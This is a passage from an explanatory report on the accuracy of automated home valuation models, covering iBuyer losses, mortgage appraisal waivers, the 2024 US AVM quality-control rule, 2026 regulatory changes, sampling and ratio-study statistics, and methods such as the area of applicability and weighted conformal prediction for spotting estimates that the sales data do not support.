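Of the three, only adverse selection has much to do with sparse sales, and it has the least direct evidence. The forecasting error would have been as large for a standard house in Phoenix with a hundred comparable sales as for any other. It was a kind of extrapolation, since the models' data included no market like that of 2021, but more sales of similar homes in earlier years would not have helped. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America review of more than 300 of the homes, and its example is Austin, a large and very busy market.

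Redfin closed its home-buying service in 2022. Columbia Business School reports that Opendoor, the largest iBuyer in the 2013–2018 data, has had persistently negative profit margins, generally between −5 and −15 percent. This is consistent with the research, but the same article puts the margins of Zillow, which no longer buys homes, in that range too. Companies like these can lose money for many reasons besides bad valuations.

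### Mortgages without an appraisal

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also stake money on automated estimates, on a much larger scale. *Mortgage Appraisal Waivers and Prepayment Speeds* (Bosshardt, Doerner and Xu, 2022) studies appraisal waivers, in which one of the two companies offers to skip the appraisal and values the home by an automated process instead.

The owner decides whether to accept an iBuyer's offer, and may know that it is too high. A borrower, by contrast, can't request an appraisal waiver, because the underwriting software determines which loans qualify, according to JVM Lending's guide *Inspection-Based Appraisal Waivers*. The software checks for enough data on the property, including reliable comparable sales, and for an acceptable loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). One type of waiver also requires a visit from a trained data collector. In principle,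 these rules exclude the homes that an AVM is most likely to misvalue because there are too few sales.

Some selection may remain. In a purchase, the automated estimate only has to confirm the price the buyer has agreed to. A refinance has no agreed price to check the estimate against, and Bosshardt and colleagues found that waivers are more common in refinances. If the software accepted the $240,000 estimate for home E, the owner could refinance for 80 percent of it, or $192,000, on a house worth $150,000.

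The record on defaults is good so far. Freddie Mac found that loans with an appraisal waiver default less often than similar loans with an appraisal. The Appraisal Institute (2025), a trade body for appraisers that has no incentive to promote waivers, cites an AEI analysis that found the same pattern among loans with similar loan-to-value ratios.

But defaults are a poor measure of valuation error. People mostly default because they can't pay, and waivers go to less risky borrowers. If house prices rise after the loan, even a badly overvalued home may soon be worth more than the debt. Freddie Mac also limits its result to waivers granted under its own rules, so the result doesn't show that an AVM would do as well on homes that don't qualify. A direct test would be to send appraisers to a random sample of homes with waivers, without telling them the price or the automated estimate.

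Appraisals are not always a safe alternative. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Generous Appraisals Hurt Loan Performance* reports on a paper from the FHFA, which regulates both companies. The paper found more missed payments on loans where the appraiser's value was higher than an AVM's, which suggests that the AVM's lower value was often justified.

In 2018, the FHFA's inspector general considered the risk from appraisal waivers minimal because only a small portion of loans were eligible, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inspector General Says GSE Appraisal Waiver Program Poses Little Risk* (2018). By September 2025, 16.5 percent of Freddie Mac's purchase loans and 11.9 percent of Fannie Mae's had a waiver, though both shares were well below their 2021 peaks. Mark Calabria, a former head of the FHFA, told Working RE (*FHFA's Massive Expansion of Appraisal Waivers*) that the pandemic-era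 waivers were meant to be temporary and that the two companies are now abandoning their safeguards.

The expansion is riskiest for loans with small down payments. The Appraisal Institute (2026) reports that about 9 percent of higher-leverage loans had waivers in March 2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. Suppose an AVM values a home at $200,000, 15 percent more than its true value of about $174,000. An iBuyer that paid the estimate would immediately lose about $26,000. A lender that lent 80 percent of the estimate, or $160,000, would still be covered if the borrower stopped paying. A lender that lent 90 percent, or $180,000, would be about $6,000 short, before the cost of repossessing and selling the house. The low default rates on earlier waivers come largely from loans with larger down payments, so they are a poor guide to how these higher-leverage loans will perform.

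## Can required testing find the failures?

Since 1 October 2025, a federal rule has required US lenders, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to test the AVMs they use for mortgage decisions, including those used when an appraisal is waived. But they choose the sample size, the benchmark and the pass mark themselves. A lender can therefore comply fully and still not find out that its AVM misvalues half the remote cottages it lends on.

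### Whom the rule covers

Congress ordered the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis, and six agencies published it in August 2024. They include the FHFA, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The agencies explain their choices in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

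The rule applies to mortgage lenders and to companies that turn mortgages into securities. It covers AVMs that help them decide whether to grant a loan on the borrower's main home, change its terms or cut a home equity credit line. It also covers the AVMs behind appraisal waivers, but Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac has to do the quality control for those, because the lender only submits a price or an estimated value for approval. Many commenters said lenders couldn't check these AVMs because the two companies don't share their data or test results.

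Whether the rule applies depends on what the AVM is used for. A bank that uses an AVM to value a house before approving a credit line needs controls for it. If the bank runs the same program a year later just to monitor its loans, the rule doesn't apply, but it applies again if the bank cuts the credit line because of the new estimate. The rule also exempts AVMs that appraisers consult and AVMs that lenders use to check a finished appraisal. It doesn't cover listing sites, iBuyers or tax assessors, because they don't make or package mortgages.

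Vendors have no duties under the rule, although several commenters wanted them to have some. The agencies replied that Congress had named lenders and issuers, and that lenders could ask their vendors for help. A lender remains responsible for an AVM it buys, even if the vendor keeps the method secret.

### Five requirements and no pass mark

Lenders must adopt policies and control systems designed to do five things:

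1. Ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates.
2. Guard against manipulated data.
3. Try to prevent conflicts of interest.
4. Make sure that someone tests and reviews a random sample of valuations.
5. Follow whichever laws against discrimination apply.

The first four come from Congress. The agencies added the fifth, under a clause that let them include any other factor they considered appropriate. They acknowledged that discrimination laws already applied to AVMs, but wanted lenders to have specific procedures for complying with those laws. Opponents called the addition redundant and costly, and two commenters said documented cases of bias in AVMs were not common.

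The rule sets no numerical threshold for any of the five requirements. It doesn't define a high level of confidence, or specify how many valuations to test, what to compare them with or how much error to accept. A lender could therefore test an AVM on homes already listed for sale, where the asking price keeps errors small, and then use it for refinances, where there is no asking price. One commenter suggested guidance on whether AVMs should use pricing information, but the rule doesn't address this.

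### The arguments over fixed standards

The agencies argue that lenders of different sizes need different controls, and that fixed standards would raise costs and soon fall behind the technology. Most commenters agreed.

A single error limit would also be hard to set. Suppose the rule required 75 percent of estimates to fall within 10 percent of the sale price. A mediocre model might pass in a suburb of near-identical houses, while a good one might fail in Vermont, where Zillow's median error is nearly three times as high as in Las Vegas. Vendors could also improve their results by returning no value for homes that are hard to value.

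A minority of commenters wanted fixed standards. One argued that borrowers deserve the same protection whether their lender is small or large. Another said community banks may prefer simple instructions. A third asked for standard confidence scores and report formats, plus basic statistics on how recent, close and similar the underlying sales are. Such statistics would show a lender when data are thin. The agencies answered that uniform standards could interfere with appropriate uses of AVMs.

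That answer is convincing for error limits but much less so for reporting. A lender compares an estimate with a sale price in the same way whether the model is a regression or a neural network, so a reporting requirement wouldn't go out of date when the technology changes. Two commenters proposed a similar compromise, with some standard tests and reports and freedom over the rest. If those reports included hit rates and separate results for different kinds of home, they would show failures that don't appear in an average.

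### Ten valuations out of 500

Suppose a lender tests 500 valuations chosen at random. Its AVM comes within 10 percent of the price for 78 percent of ordinary homes but for only 50 percent of remote rural ones, which make up 2 percent of its valuations (all invented figures). The expected overall result is

0.98 × 78% + 0.02 × 50% = 77.4%

That is about 0.6 points lower than it would be if the AVM did as well on rural homes as on the rest. But a sample of 500 has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The lender would need about 22,000 valuations for a 0.6-point drop to equal two standard errors.

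The lender could look at the rural homes separately, but the sample contains only about ten of them. If half of all rural estimates come within 10 percent of the price, there is a one in six chance that seven or more of the ten will, which would look normal. A standard significance test would detect the problem about 62 percent of the time.

Even that assumes the lender already suspects rural homes. Otherwise, it has to check every segment. With 50 segments of ten valuations each, the same test would raise two or three false alarms on average, so the rural result might be one of several that look bad. Rarer homes may not appear in the sample at all. If one valuation in 500 is of a castle, a sample of 500 has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

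Random sampling is still useful because it stops lenders and vendors from picking easy cases and gives an unbiased estimate of average accuracy.

### Sampling each segment separately

The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the lender divides its valuations into segments and draws a random sample from each. The rule does not prohibit this. The table compares three ways to test the AVM in the example.

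| Sampling plan | Valuations tested | Rural homes among them | Standard error, rural | Standard error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 | About 10 | 16 points | 1.9 points |
| 400 ordinary homes, 100 rural | 500 | 100 | 5 points | 2.0 points |
| Random | 5,000 | About 100 | 5 points | 0.6 points |

The second plan measures rural accuracy as precisely as a random sample ten times the size, and the overall accuracy figure loses almost no precision. When calculating the overall figure, the lender has to weight each segment by its true share, 2 percent for rural homes and 98 percent for the rest. Otherwise rural homes would count for ten times their true share.

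Testing one suspect segment is therefore cheap, but a lender that doesn't know which segment to suspect has to test them all. Taking 100 valuations from each of 50 segments requires 5,000 in total. Comparing them with new appraisals at $500 each (an invented price) would cost $2.5 million instead of $250,000. Using sale prices would cost much less, but they are scarce in the segments that most need testing.

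Smaller samples would be enough to find the worst failures. About 20 valuations give a roughly four in five chance of detecting a drop from 78 to 50 percent. Detecting a drop to 68 percent takes more than 100 valuations.

The choice of segments matters as much as the sample size. A lender that divides its valuations by county won't notice that the AVM fails on houses above 250 square metres if each county has only a few of them. Dividing each of 50 counties by three size groups and three age groups gives 450 segments, and taking 100 valuations from each would require 45,000.

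Small lenders can't do this alone. A bank that makes 500 loans a year would need ten years to collect 100 rural ones, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then. Commenters told the agencies that most community banks lack the staff and loan volume for disparate impact testing, and that small credit unions have too little data for statistically meaningful fair lending tests. One warned that the nondiscrimination requirement could push such banks back to appraisals and discourage rural mortgage lending.

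A shared test would solve the problem of small samples. If 200 such banks pooled their results for the same AVM, they would have about 2,000 rural valuations a year. Several commenters proposed an independent body to test AVMs for everyone. The agencies said such testers could be useful but let lenders decide whether to hire them.

### How tax assessors test their values

Tax assessors already use numerical standards. In a ratio study, an assessor divides each sold home's assessed value by its sale price and checks whether the ratios are close to the intended level, similar to each other and the same for cheap and expensive homes. Take four invented sales:

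| Home | Sale price | Assessed value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.20 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $210,000 | 1.05 |
| 3 | $300,000 | $300,000 | 1.00 |
| 4 | $600,000 | $540,000 | 0.90 |

The median ratio is 1.025. The IAAO's 2013 standard accepts anything from 0.90 to 1.10, so the overall level passes.

The coefficient of dispersion measures how much the ratios vary. It is their average distance from the median, as a percentage of the median. Here it is 8.5, which also passes, because the standard allows up to 15 for older or mixed housing.

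The price-related differential compares cheap and expensive homes:

average ratio ÷ (total assessed value / total sale price) = 1.0375 ÷ 0.975 = 1.06

The first average counts every home equally, while the second gives more weight to expensive ones. A result above 1 means the assessor values cheap homes at a larger share of their price than expensive ones. The accepted range is 0.98 to 1.03, so these assessments fail. With a 1 percent tax, the owner of home 1 pays 1.2 percent of its price and the owner of home 4 pays 0.9 percent.

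This test would also be useful for lenders, because the median error and the share of estimates within 10 percent of the sale price ignore the direction of errors. The results need careful interpretation, however, because unusually low sale prices also push the differential above 1.

Assessors have long used fixed limits in ratio studies, which weakens the claim that no common standard is possible. But these studies, like the lender's test, can miss errors in a small segment. Suppose the ratios for 98 percent of homes differ from the median by an average of 8 percent, and the ratios for the other 2 percent differ by an average of 60 percent. Including that 2 percent raises the coefficient of dispersion only from 8 to about 9. To detect the errors, the assessor has to do a separate ratio study of those homes, using the few sales available.

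### Judging compliance from few sales

Suppose a village's assessments are 15 percent too high, which violates the standard, and individual ratios vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. The median ratio would still fall inside the accepted range by chance nearly one time in five with ten sales, but almost never with 100. An unlucky sample could also make a village with good assessments fail.

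Testing a model adds another source of chance, because the result depends partly on which sales the assessor uses to train the model and which to test it. When few sales are available, a model may pass with one split and fail with another. Readers can't tell from a single published result how much it depended on the split.

One solution is to repeat the split hundreds of times, retraining the model and recording the test results each time. Researchers who tried this 750 times with three kinds of model (a linear regression, boosted trees and a regression whose coefficients vary by location) found that the results formed bell curves. An assessor can use such a curve to estimate the probability that the model breaks the standard. If the model breaks it in 300 of 750 splits, for example, a pass on any one split is very weak evidence that the model is sound.

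This is better than relying on one split, but it can't replace missing sales. Every split reuses the same sales, so the curve mainly shows how much the result depends on the split. If none of the village's 40 sales was of a large farmhouse, the model could pass all 750 tests and still overvalue every large farmhouse by half. The trees in a random forest agree with each other because they also reuse the same sales.

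### Discrimination law after 2026

Several federal measures in 2026 affect AVM testing, though none amends the five requirements. Two concern disparate impact, a legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Suppose a lender uses the same AVM for everyone, but it undervalues homes more often in Black neighbourhoods. Under this theory, a borrower wouldn't have to prove that the lender meant to discriminate. The lender would have to justify using the AVM, and the borrower could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the lender's purpose.

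On 22 April 2026, the CFPB removed the theory of disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with effect from 21 July. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states the bureau's view that the act doesn't recognise disparate impact at all. The bureau had never taken this position, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), which also reports that most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading.

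The change affects what lenders must do to meet the AVM rule's fifth requirement, because that requirement refers to whichever nondiscrimination laws apply. The wording of the rule, which the CFPB placed in a different regulation, stays the same. Lenders still can't treat applicants differently because of race, for instance by using a stricter AVM for Black borrowers. But under the credit regulation they have less legal reason to check whether a neutral AVM makes more errors in some neighbourhoods than in others.

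That could weaken accuracy testing too. Lenders have had few reasons to look beyond their average error, and comparing neighbourhoods by race is one of them. The comparison can reveal problems such as the excess of overvalued homes in Chicago's Black ZIP codes. A lender can still justify it under the first requirement, since an AVM that is unreliable in part of a city doesn't warrant a high level of confidence there.

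The other measure concerns the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home valuation. In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulations. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains that courts alone would then set the standards. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) reports that HUD was following an earlier executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible.

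HUD's proposal is narrower than the CFPB's rule. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), and HUD can't overturn that by repealing a regulation. A lender whose AVM produces unequal results could still be sued, but would have less official guidance on what it has to prove. Lenders would therefore still have a reason to check AVM results by neighbourhood, though it would be harder to know which check would satisfy a court.

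### More use of AVMs, softer guidance

Executive Order 14393 of 13 March 2026, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Federal Register, 2026), directs regulators to consider changing appraisal rules to expand the use of alternative valuation models and AI valuation tools, and to consider requiring fewer appraisals for low-risk loans. The order sets no accuracy tests for the tools it promotes, and it leaves the AVM rule in force.

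Its two examples of low-risk loans carry different risks. One is refinancing with a low loan-to-value ratio, which protects the lender even if the AVM is 20 percent too high. The other is small loans, many of which are on cheap homes, where percentage errors tend to be largest. The lender can't lose much on any one of these loans, but the error may still matter a lot to the borrower.

The order may also affect how examiners enforce the rule. It asks regulators to consider judging mortgage lending more on how well a lender's policies work and less on process, and to let lenders correct good-faith technical errors before any penalty. A lender with a poor AVM test might get more time to fix it. But examiners who focus on results might also ask whether the test could have found any failures, which would be an improvement.

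In a letter of 29 May, lenders' groups pressed the FHFA to speed up its work on valuation (Dodd Frank Update, 2026). According to America's Credit Unions' *Ongoing pursuit of updating appraisal requirements*, one of their requests is to let borrowers, agents and loan officers submit authenticated photos of the property. Photos could reveal a ruined interior that no database records. But authentication can show only that a photo is genuine, and borrowers who want a high valuation may leave out the worst room.

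The guidance that lenders use to test their models has also changed. The agencies had cited existing guidance as one reason not to put detailed standards in the AVM rule. That guidance included a 2011 document on model risk, meaning the risk of loss from decisions based on a model's output. The banking agencies replaced that document on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks won't face supervisory criticism merely for not following it.

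The new guidance still sensibly recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, examining outliers and monitoring models bought from vendors. It also warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty. A bank that followed this advice would investigate an error like the one on home E after the sale. But the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it gives the least help to smaller banks, which have the fewest loans to test.

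The AVM rule is a regulation, so it still binds banks of every size. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) doesn't list the agencies' 2010 appraisal guidelines, which have an appendix on AVMs, among the documents it withdraws. The new guidance covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI, so it's unclear whether it covers AVMs in which a language model reads the listing and a boosted tree model then predicts the price. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

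### A study of a public appraisal database

The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act could eventually do more for testing than the other measures, but so far it only requires a study. The California Senate Office of Research's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) reports that the Act became law on 10 July 2026. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, has 240 days from then, until early March 2027, to report on whether the government could create a public database of appraisals.

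The database would combine records from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and several government departments. U.S. Congress' *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) requires the study to consider whether the database could also include values produced by AVMs, records going back to 2017 and links to existing public data on mortgage applications. The stated purpose is to help determine whether appraisers, lenders and valuation technologies serve the entire housing market. The study must also weigh risks to privacy and to competition between valuation companies.

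Such a database could supply the pooled sample that small lenders lack. A researcher could select a few thousand remote rural homes across the country and compare AVM estimates with appraisals and later sale prices. For a fair test, the database would also have to record the homes for which an AVM returned no value. It would have to date each estimate too, so that users could exclude those made after the home was listed.

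For federally backed loans, the act also requires lenders to have a procedure for borrowers who ask for a second look at a valuation. These requests may turn up some errors that random samples miss, since the borrower knows the house. But borrowers have little reason to complain about a valuation that is too high, so complaints will mostly reveal homes that the AVM undervalued.

### European bank rules

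The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination are more specific than the US rule about what a test should involve. Under the guidelines, banks that use statistical valuation models should regularly compare the estimates with transaction prices. The models should also be specific to the property and location, and based on a large enough and representative sample of sales. The US rule does not specifically require any of this.

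But the guidelines don't set an error limit either, and a representative sample contains few unusual homes. A European bank that reports only one average could miss the same rural segment as the lender with 500 valuations.

The guidelines also limit how far a bank can rely on a model when it grants a loan. A valuer should normally inspect the home inside and out. In well-developed housing markets, the valuer may instead work from a desk with a model's help, but remains responsible for the result. The desk valuer's review should prevent some extrapolation errors, but it helps much less with a house whose interior is ruined, because the valuer won't see damage that the database doesn't record.

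## How to detect a prediction the data do not support

A valuer can look up the sales behind an estimate, and a computer can do the same for every home before anyone relies on the figure. This check shows whether the training data include enough similar homes to support the estimate, but it can't reveal a ruined interior. It doesn't need the home's own sale price, so a lender can run it on the day of the loan.

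### Counting comparable sales

The simplest check counts recent sales of similar homes nearby. As a hypothetical example, a lender might require at least five sales within a kilometre, in the past year, with floor areas within 20 percent of the home's. This rule is easy to understand, but people can disagree about which few features must match. The count can also overstate the evidence. If all five sales are flats that one developer sold in one building in the same month, their prices all reflect whatever was unusual about that building.

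The maximum age of sales is probably the hardest limit to set. Kmen, Navratil and Giannopoulos (2026), in *When Today's Accuracy Fails Tomorrow*, tested how long old sales stay useful, using 44,498 new-build apartments sold in Vienna between 2010 and 2022. They trained each model on a four-year window of sales, tested it on every later year, then moved the window forward and repeated this. They argue that the usual test, on random sales from the training period, measures only how well a model estimates missing prices within that period.

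Their location-based models held up well as far as nine years ahead, but the test was mild because it covered a period of fairly stable interest rates and a uniform kind of home. Some of the travel-time features also describe the city in 2022, which nobody forecasting from 2013 could have known. The result doesn't justify a lender using nine-year-old comparables.

### The area of applicability

Instead of setting a limit for each feature, a modeller can combine them all into one distance. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed such a measure for environmental maps, where researchers often train a model on a few clusters of field samples and then apply it to a whole continent. For two homes *a* and *b*, the distance is

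d(*a*, *b*) = √(Σⱼ [*wⱼ* (*aⱼ* − *bⱼ*) / *σⱼ*]²)

Here *σⱼ* is the standard deviation of feature *j* in the training data, and *wⱼ* is the feature's importance, for example how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that feature's values. The dissimilarity index is then

DI = distance to the nearest training home / average distance between training homes

In the paper's own illustration, the nearest training point is 114.05 away and the average distance is 124.1, which gives an index of 0.92.

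Whether 0.92 is too high depends on how the modeller tested the model. In cross-validation, as in the Toronto and Pakistani tests, the modeller splits the training data into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the same index for every training point, using the nearest point in a different group. The threshold is the highest of these values after removing outliers, which lie above the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the quartiles. Points at or below the threshold belong to the area of applicability, where the error measured in cross-validation should apply on average. The point at 0.92 is outside this area because it exceeds the threshold.

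The 300-square-metre house shows why the grouping matters. Suppose a hundred homes, evenly spread between 50 and 150 square metres, have sold, and floor area is the only feature. The house is 150 square metres larger than the sold home closest to it in size. Two sold homes differ by 34 square metres on average, and dividing 150 by 34 gives the house an index of 4.4. A 149-square-metre home would have an index close to zero.

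With random groups, nearly every sold home differs in size by only about 1 square metre from a home in another group. The threshold is therefore about 0.03, and the area of applicability ends at 151 square metres, which is much too strict. If the modeller instead holds out one size band at a time (50 to 70 square metres, 70 to 90 and so on), the threshold rises to 0.56 and the area extends to about 169 square metres. The measured error also rises, because each test is harder. The 300-square-metre house is outside the area in both cases.

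*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose the groups. The program tries many groupings and keeps the one in which the distances between test and training points best match the distances between the training points and the places where the model will be used. An AVM vendor knows where the unsold homes are, so it could use this method, which would give a fairer test than a random split or the removal of whole districts. But the program matches distances on the map, so it treats a lone mansion among small houses as close to its neighbours.

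### How well does the index work?

Meyer and Pebesma tested the index on 972 artificial prediction problems. They invented a quantity that depends on Europe's climate, trained random forests on 25 to 100 locations and compared the predictions with the true values everywhere else. Inside the area of applicability, the error was close to the cross-validated error on average, and outside it was much larger. In the one case they describe in detail, with true values between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside. The index correlated fairly well with the size of the error (0.71), while the spread between the trees' predictions followed a quite different pattern.

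House prices would be a harder test because they are noisy, whereas the invented quantity was an exact function of the climate. Even in this easier test, forecasts of the error's size based on the index explained only 21 percent of its variation, on average, inside the area. The index is better at showing where the data no longer support a prediction than at ranking homes inside the area by their likely error.

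The threshold is partly a convention. In Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint, it is the 95th percentile of the training values, which gave 0.59 in that detailed case, compared with 0.64 under the published rule. According to the preprint, replacing a feature with its logarithm also strongly affects the area of applicability, even though it leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged.

A bigger worry for valuation is that the importance weights come from the model being checked. If every sold home has mains water, the model gives water supply no weight, so a farmhouse with a well gets the same index as its neighbours and the check misses the difference. A simple safeguard is to flag any home with a feature value that never appears among the sales.

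One odd sale can also make a whole type of home look supported, because the index depends only on the nearest sale. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) therefore count all the training points within the threshold. A count of zero means the new point is outside the area of applicability. In a similar simulation with 100 randomly placed training points, error forecasts based on this count explained 74 percent of the variation in the true error, compared with 57 percent for forecasts based on the index. With clustered points, the figures were 71 and 40 percent.

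A castle whose only match is one other castle may have a low index, but its count is 1. If that other castle was sold to a relative at a discount, nothing else in the data would correct the error.

### Why agreement between models proves little

Lenders often compare several AVMs and take agreement as reassurance. For any set of estimates of one home,

average squared error = (error of the average estimate)² + spread²

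and only the spread is visible before the home sells. Suppose five vendors value home E at $228,000, $234,000, $240,000, $246,000 and $252,000. The spread is about $8,500, but the average is $90,000 too high. If all five use the same county records and the same sales, they can easily be wrong together.

Comparing different kinds of model can help detect an unsupported prediction, but the models sometimes agree on one. For the 300-square-metre house, linear regression and the ReLU network both predict about €700,000 because both extend a straight line, even though no sale supports that price.

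*Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping* explains that a random forest's prediction ranges describe uncertainty given the model and its data, but not whether those data represent the places being mapped. It therefore puts the area of applicability in a separate group of methods.

### Reweighting past errors

A lender may know that its homes differ from the ones that sold, and still want a price range for them. Ordinary conformal prediction counts every past error equally, so it gives too much say to the types of home that sell often. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each past error by

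*w*(*x*) = p_stock(*x*) / p_sales(*x*)

which is the same correction that modellers use for average error. Each calibration sale *i* gets the share

*w*(*xᵢ*) / [*w*(*x₁*) + … + *w*(*xₙ*) + *w*(*x*)]

where *x* is the new home. To build a 90 percent range, the modeller sorts the past errors from smallest to largest and adds up their shares until the total reaches 90 percent. The error at that point sets the half-width of the range. The new home has a share too, and since nobody knows its error yet, the method treats that error as infinite.

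One test of this used 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections and deliberately changed the mix of test cases. Averaged over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90 percent ranges contained the true value only 82.2 percent of the time, while the weighted ranges contained it 90.8 percent of the time.

In that experiment the researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift. A lender would have to estimate them, for example by training a classifier to distinguish the homes it needs to value from the homes in the sales data. If the classifier gives a home probability *p* of being one the lender needs to value, the home's weight is proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*). Cook County's staff already run a similar check when they test whether a home's features predict that it sold. Estimated weights worked about as well as the true ones on the wing-section data, which had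 only five features.

When the classifier was a random forest, about 2 percent of cases had a probability of exactly 1, which made the weight infinite. The researchers capped the probability at 0.99 to keep the calculation running. In an AVM, such a cap would hide the warning a lender most needs. An infinite weight marks a type of home that exists but doesn't appear among the sales, and the cap makes that type look merely rare.

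*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability (2022)* stresses that the weights also have to be exact or nearly exact. Like the correction for average error, the method fails if sold homes have fresh paint that nobody records.

### Ten sales that count as three

Unequal weights reduce the amount of data behind a range. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

*n̂* = (*w₁* + … + *wₙ*)² / (*w₁²* + … + *wₙ²*)

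If all the weights are equal, this is simply *n*. Now take ten calibration sales: a large old house with weight 9, a smaller old house with weight 3, and eight modern flats with weight 0.5 each. The weights add up to 16 and their squares to 92, so

*n̂* = 16² / 92 = 2.8

The lender has ten sales but only about as much evidence as three would give. In the wing-section experiment, coverage varied more between splits with the weighted method than with the ordinary one. When the researchers used the ordinary method with only *n̂* calibration points, coverage varied about as much as it had with the weighted method, so the formula described the loss of evidence well. The ranges that Hjort and colleagues built for Oslo give nearby sales more weight and lose evidence in the same way, but Oslo has plenty of sales.

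The ten sales may not support a finite range for some homes. If the new home is another large old house with weight 9, the total weight is 25 and the new home's share is 36 percent. The ten known errors add up to only 64 percent, short of the required 90 percent, so the range has no limits. If the new home is another modern flat, its share is 3 percent and the range is finite.

A 90 percent range is finite only if the new home's weight is at most one ninth of the combined weight of the calibration sales. If all the weights are equal, this requires at least nine calibration sales.

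### A range without similar sales

If a type of home never appears among the sales, p_sales(*x*) is zero and the weight is undefined. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case because their guarantee requires every kind of home in the new mix to have some chance of appearing in the old one. Reweighting therefore can't produce a range for the 300-square-metre house.

A finite range then has to come from an assumption. Suppose an appraiser is confident that each square metre beyond 150 adds between nothing and €2,000. The average price of such houses is then between €400,000 and €700,000. Allowing another €60,000 on each side for the scatter in prices widens the range to between €340,000 and €760,000. A cautious lender could use that range, but its width comes from the appraiser's judgement, so presenting it as equivalent to a calibrated 90 percent range would be misleading.

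### Screening a portfolio for unusual homes

A bank that revalues thousands of homes at once needs to decide how many odd ones to look at. Conformal novelty detection turns any measure of oddness, such as the dissimilarity index, into a probability. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, give the standard formula:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

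If two of 99 calibration homes score at least as high as the new home, *p* is 0.03. When the new home comes from the same process as the others, *p* is 0.05 or lower at most 5 percent of the time.

In a portfolio of 1,000 ordinary homes, that rule could still flag 50 of them. The usual remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the *p* values from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is no more than 0.1 × *k*/1,000, and flags the homes with the *k* lowest values. This keeps the expected share of flags that are false to at most 10 percent, but it needs a lot of calibration data. With 99 calibration homes, *p* can't fall below 0.01, so the bank would have to flag at least 100 homes or none. To flag a single castle, the bank would need at least 9,999 calibration homes.

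Wu and colleagues work on a harder version of the problem, in which each value is ordinary but the combination is odd, such as a payment that is common in general but very unusual for one group of customers. A $400,000 house in New Trier is a similar case. Comparing each case only with similar ones shrinks the effective sample size, so they also use the new cases to estimate what is normal. Their guarantee on false flags requires old and new cases to have the same mix of features, although they report that the method tolerates some shift. In valuation, the method may be most useful for cleaning sales data, because it can pick out prices that are unusual for a particular home.

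### When should a model return no value?

All of these checks produce a score, and the lender has to decide from that score whether to accept the estimate. If it accepts every estimate, it will rely on the ones with the worst errors, but rejecting every doubtful estimate means paying for many unnecessary appraisals.

A published hit rate can overstate how often a model gives a lender a usable value. The European AVM Alliance, a group of vendors, excludes requests that lack the required data from the hit rate in its *European Standards for Statistical Valuation Methods for Residential Properties* (2022). Suppose a lender asks for 1,000 values, 900 requests have enough data, the model values 810 homes, and 729 of those values pass the lender's own rules. The alliance's hit rate is 90 percent (810 of 900), but only 73 percent of the 1,000 requests produced a usable value.

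A good way to choose the cut-off is to rank past requests by support, leave out the least supported first, and plot the error against the share of requests that remains. The table shows the results for 1,000 invented requests. It assumes that an appraisal costs $500 and always avoids a large error, which overstates how reliable appraisals are.

| Hit rate | Values off by more than 20% | As a share of values returned | Homes sent to an appraiser | Cost per extra large error avoided |
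|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78 | 7.8% | 0 | – |
| 95% | 53 | 5.6% | 50 | $1,000 |
| 85% | 33 | 3.9% | 150 | $2,500 |
| 70% | 21 | 3.0% | 300 | $6,250 |

The first 50 appraisals are well worth their price, but the last 150 may not be. If a large error costs the lender $2,000 on average, it should stop after the first 50 and let the model value the other 95 percent of homes. The lender can use the same curve to test the score. If the share of large errors stays near 7.8 percent however many homes the lender leaves out, the score is useless for finding those errors, even if the vendor explains it well.

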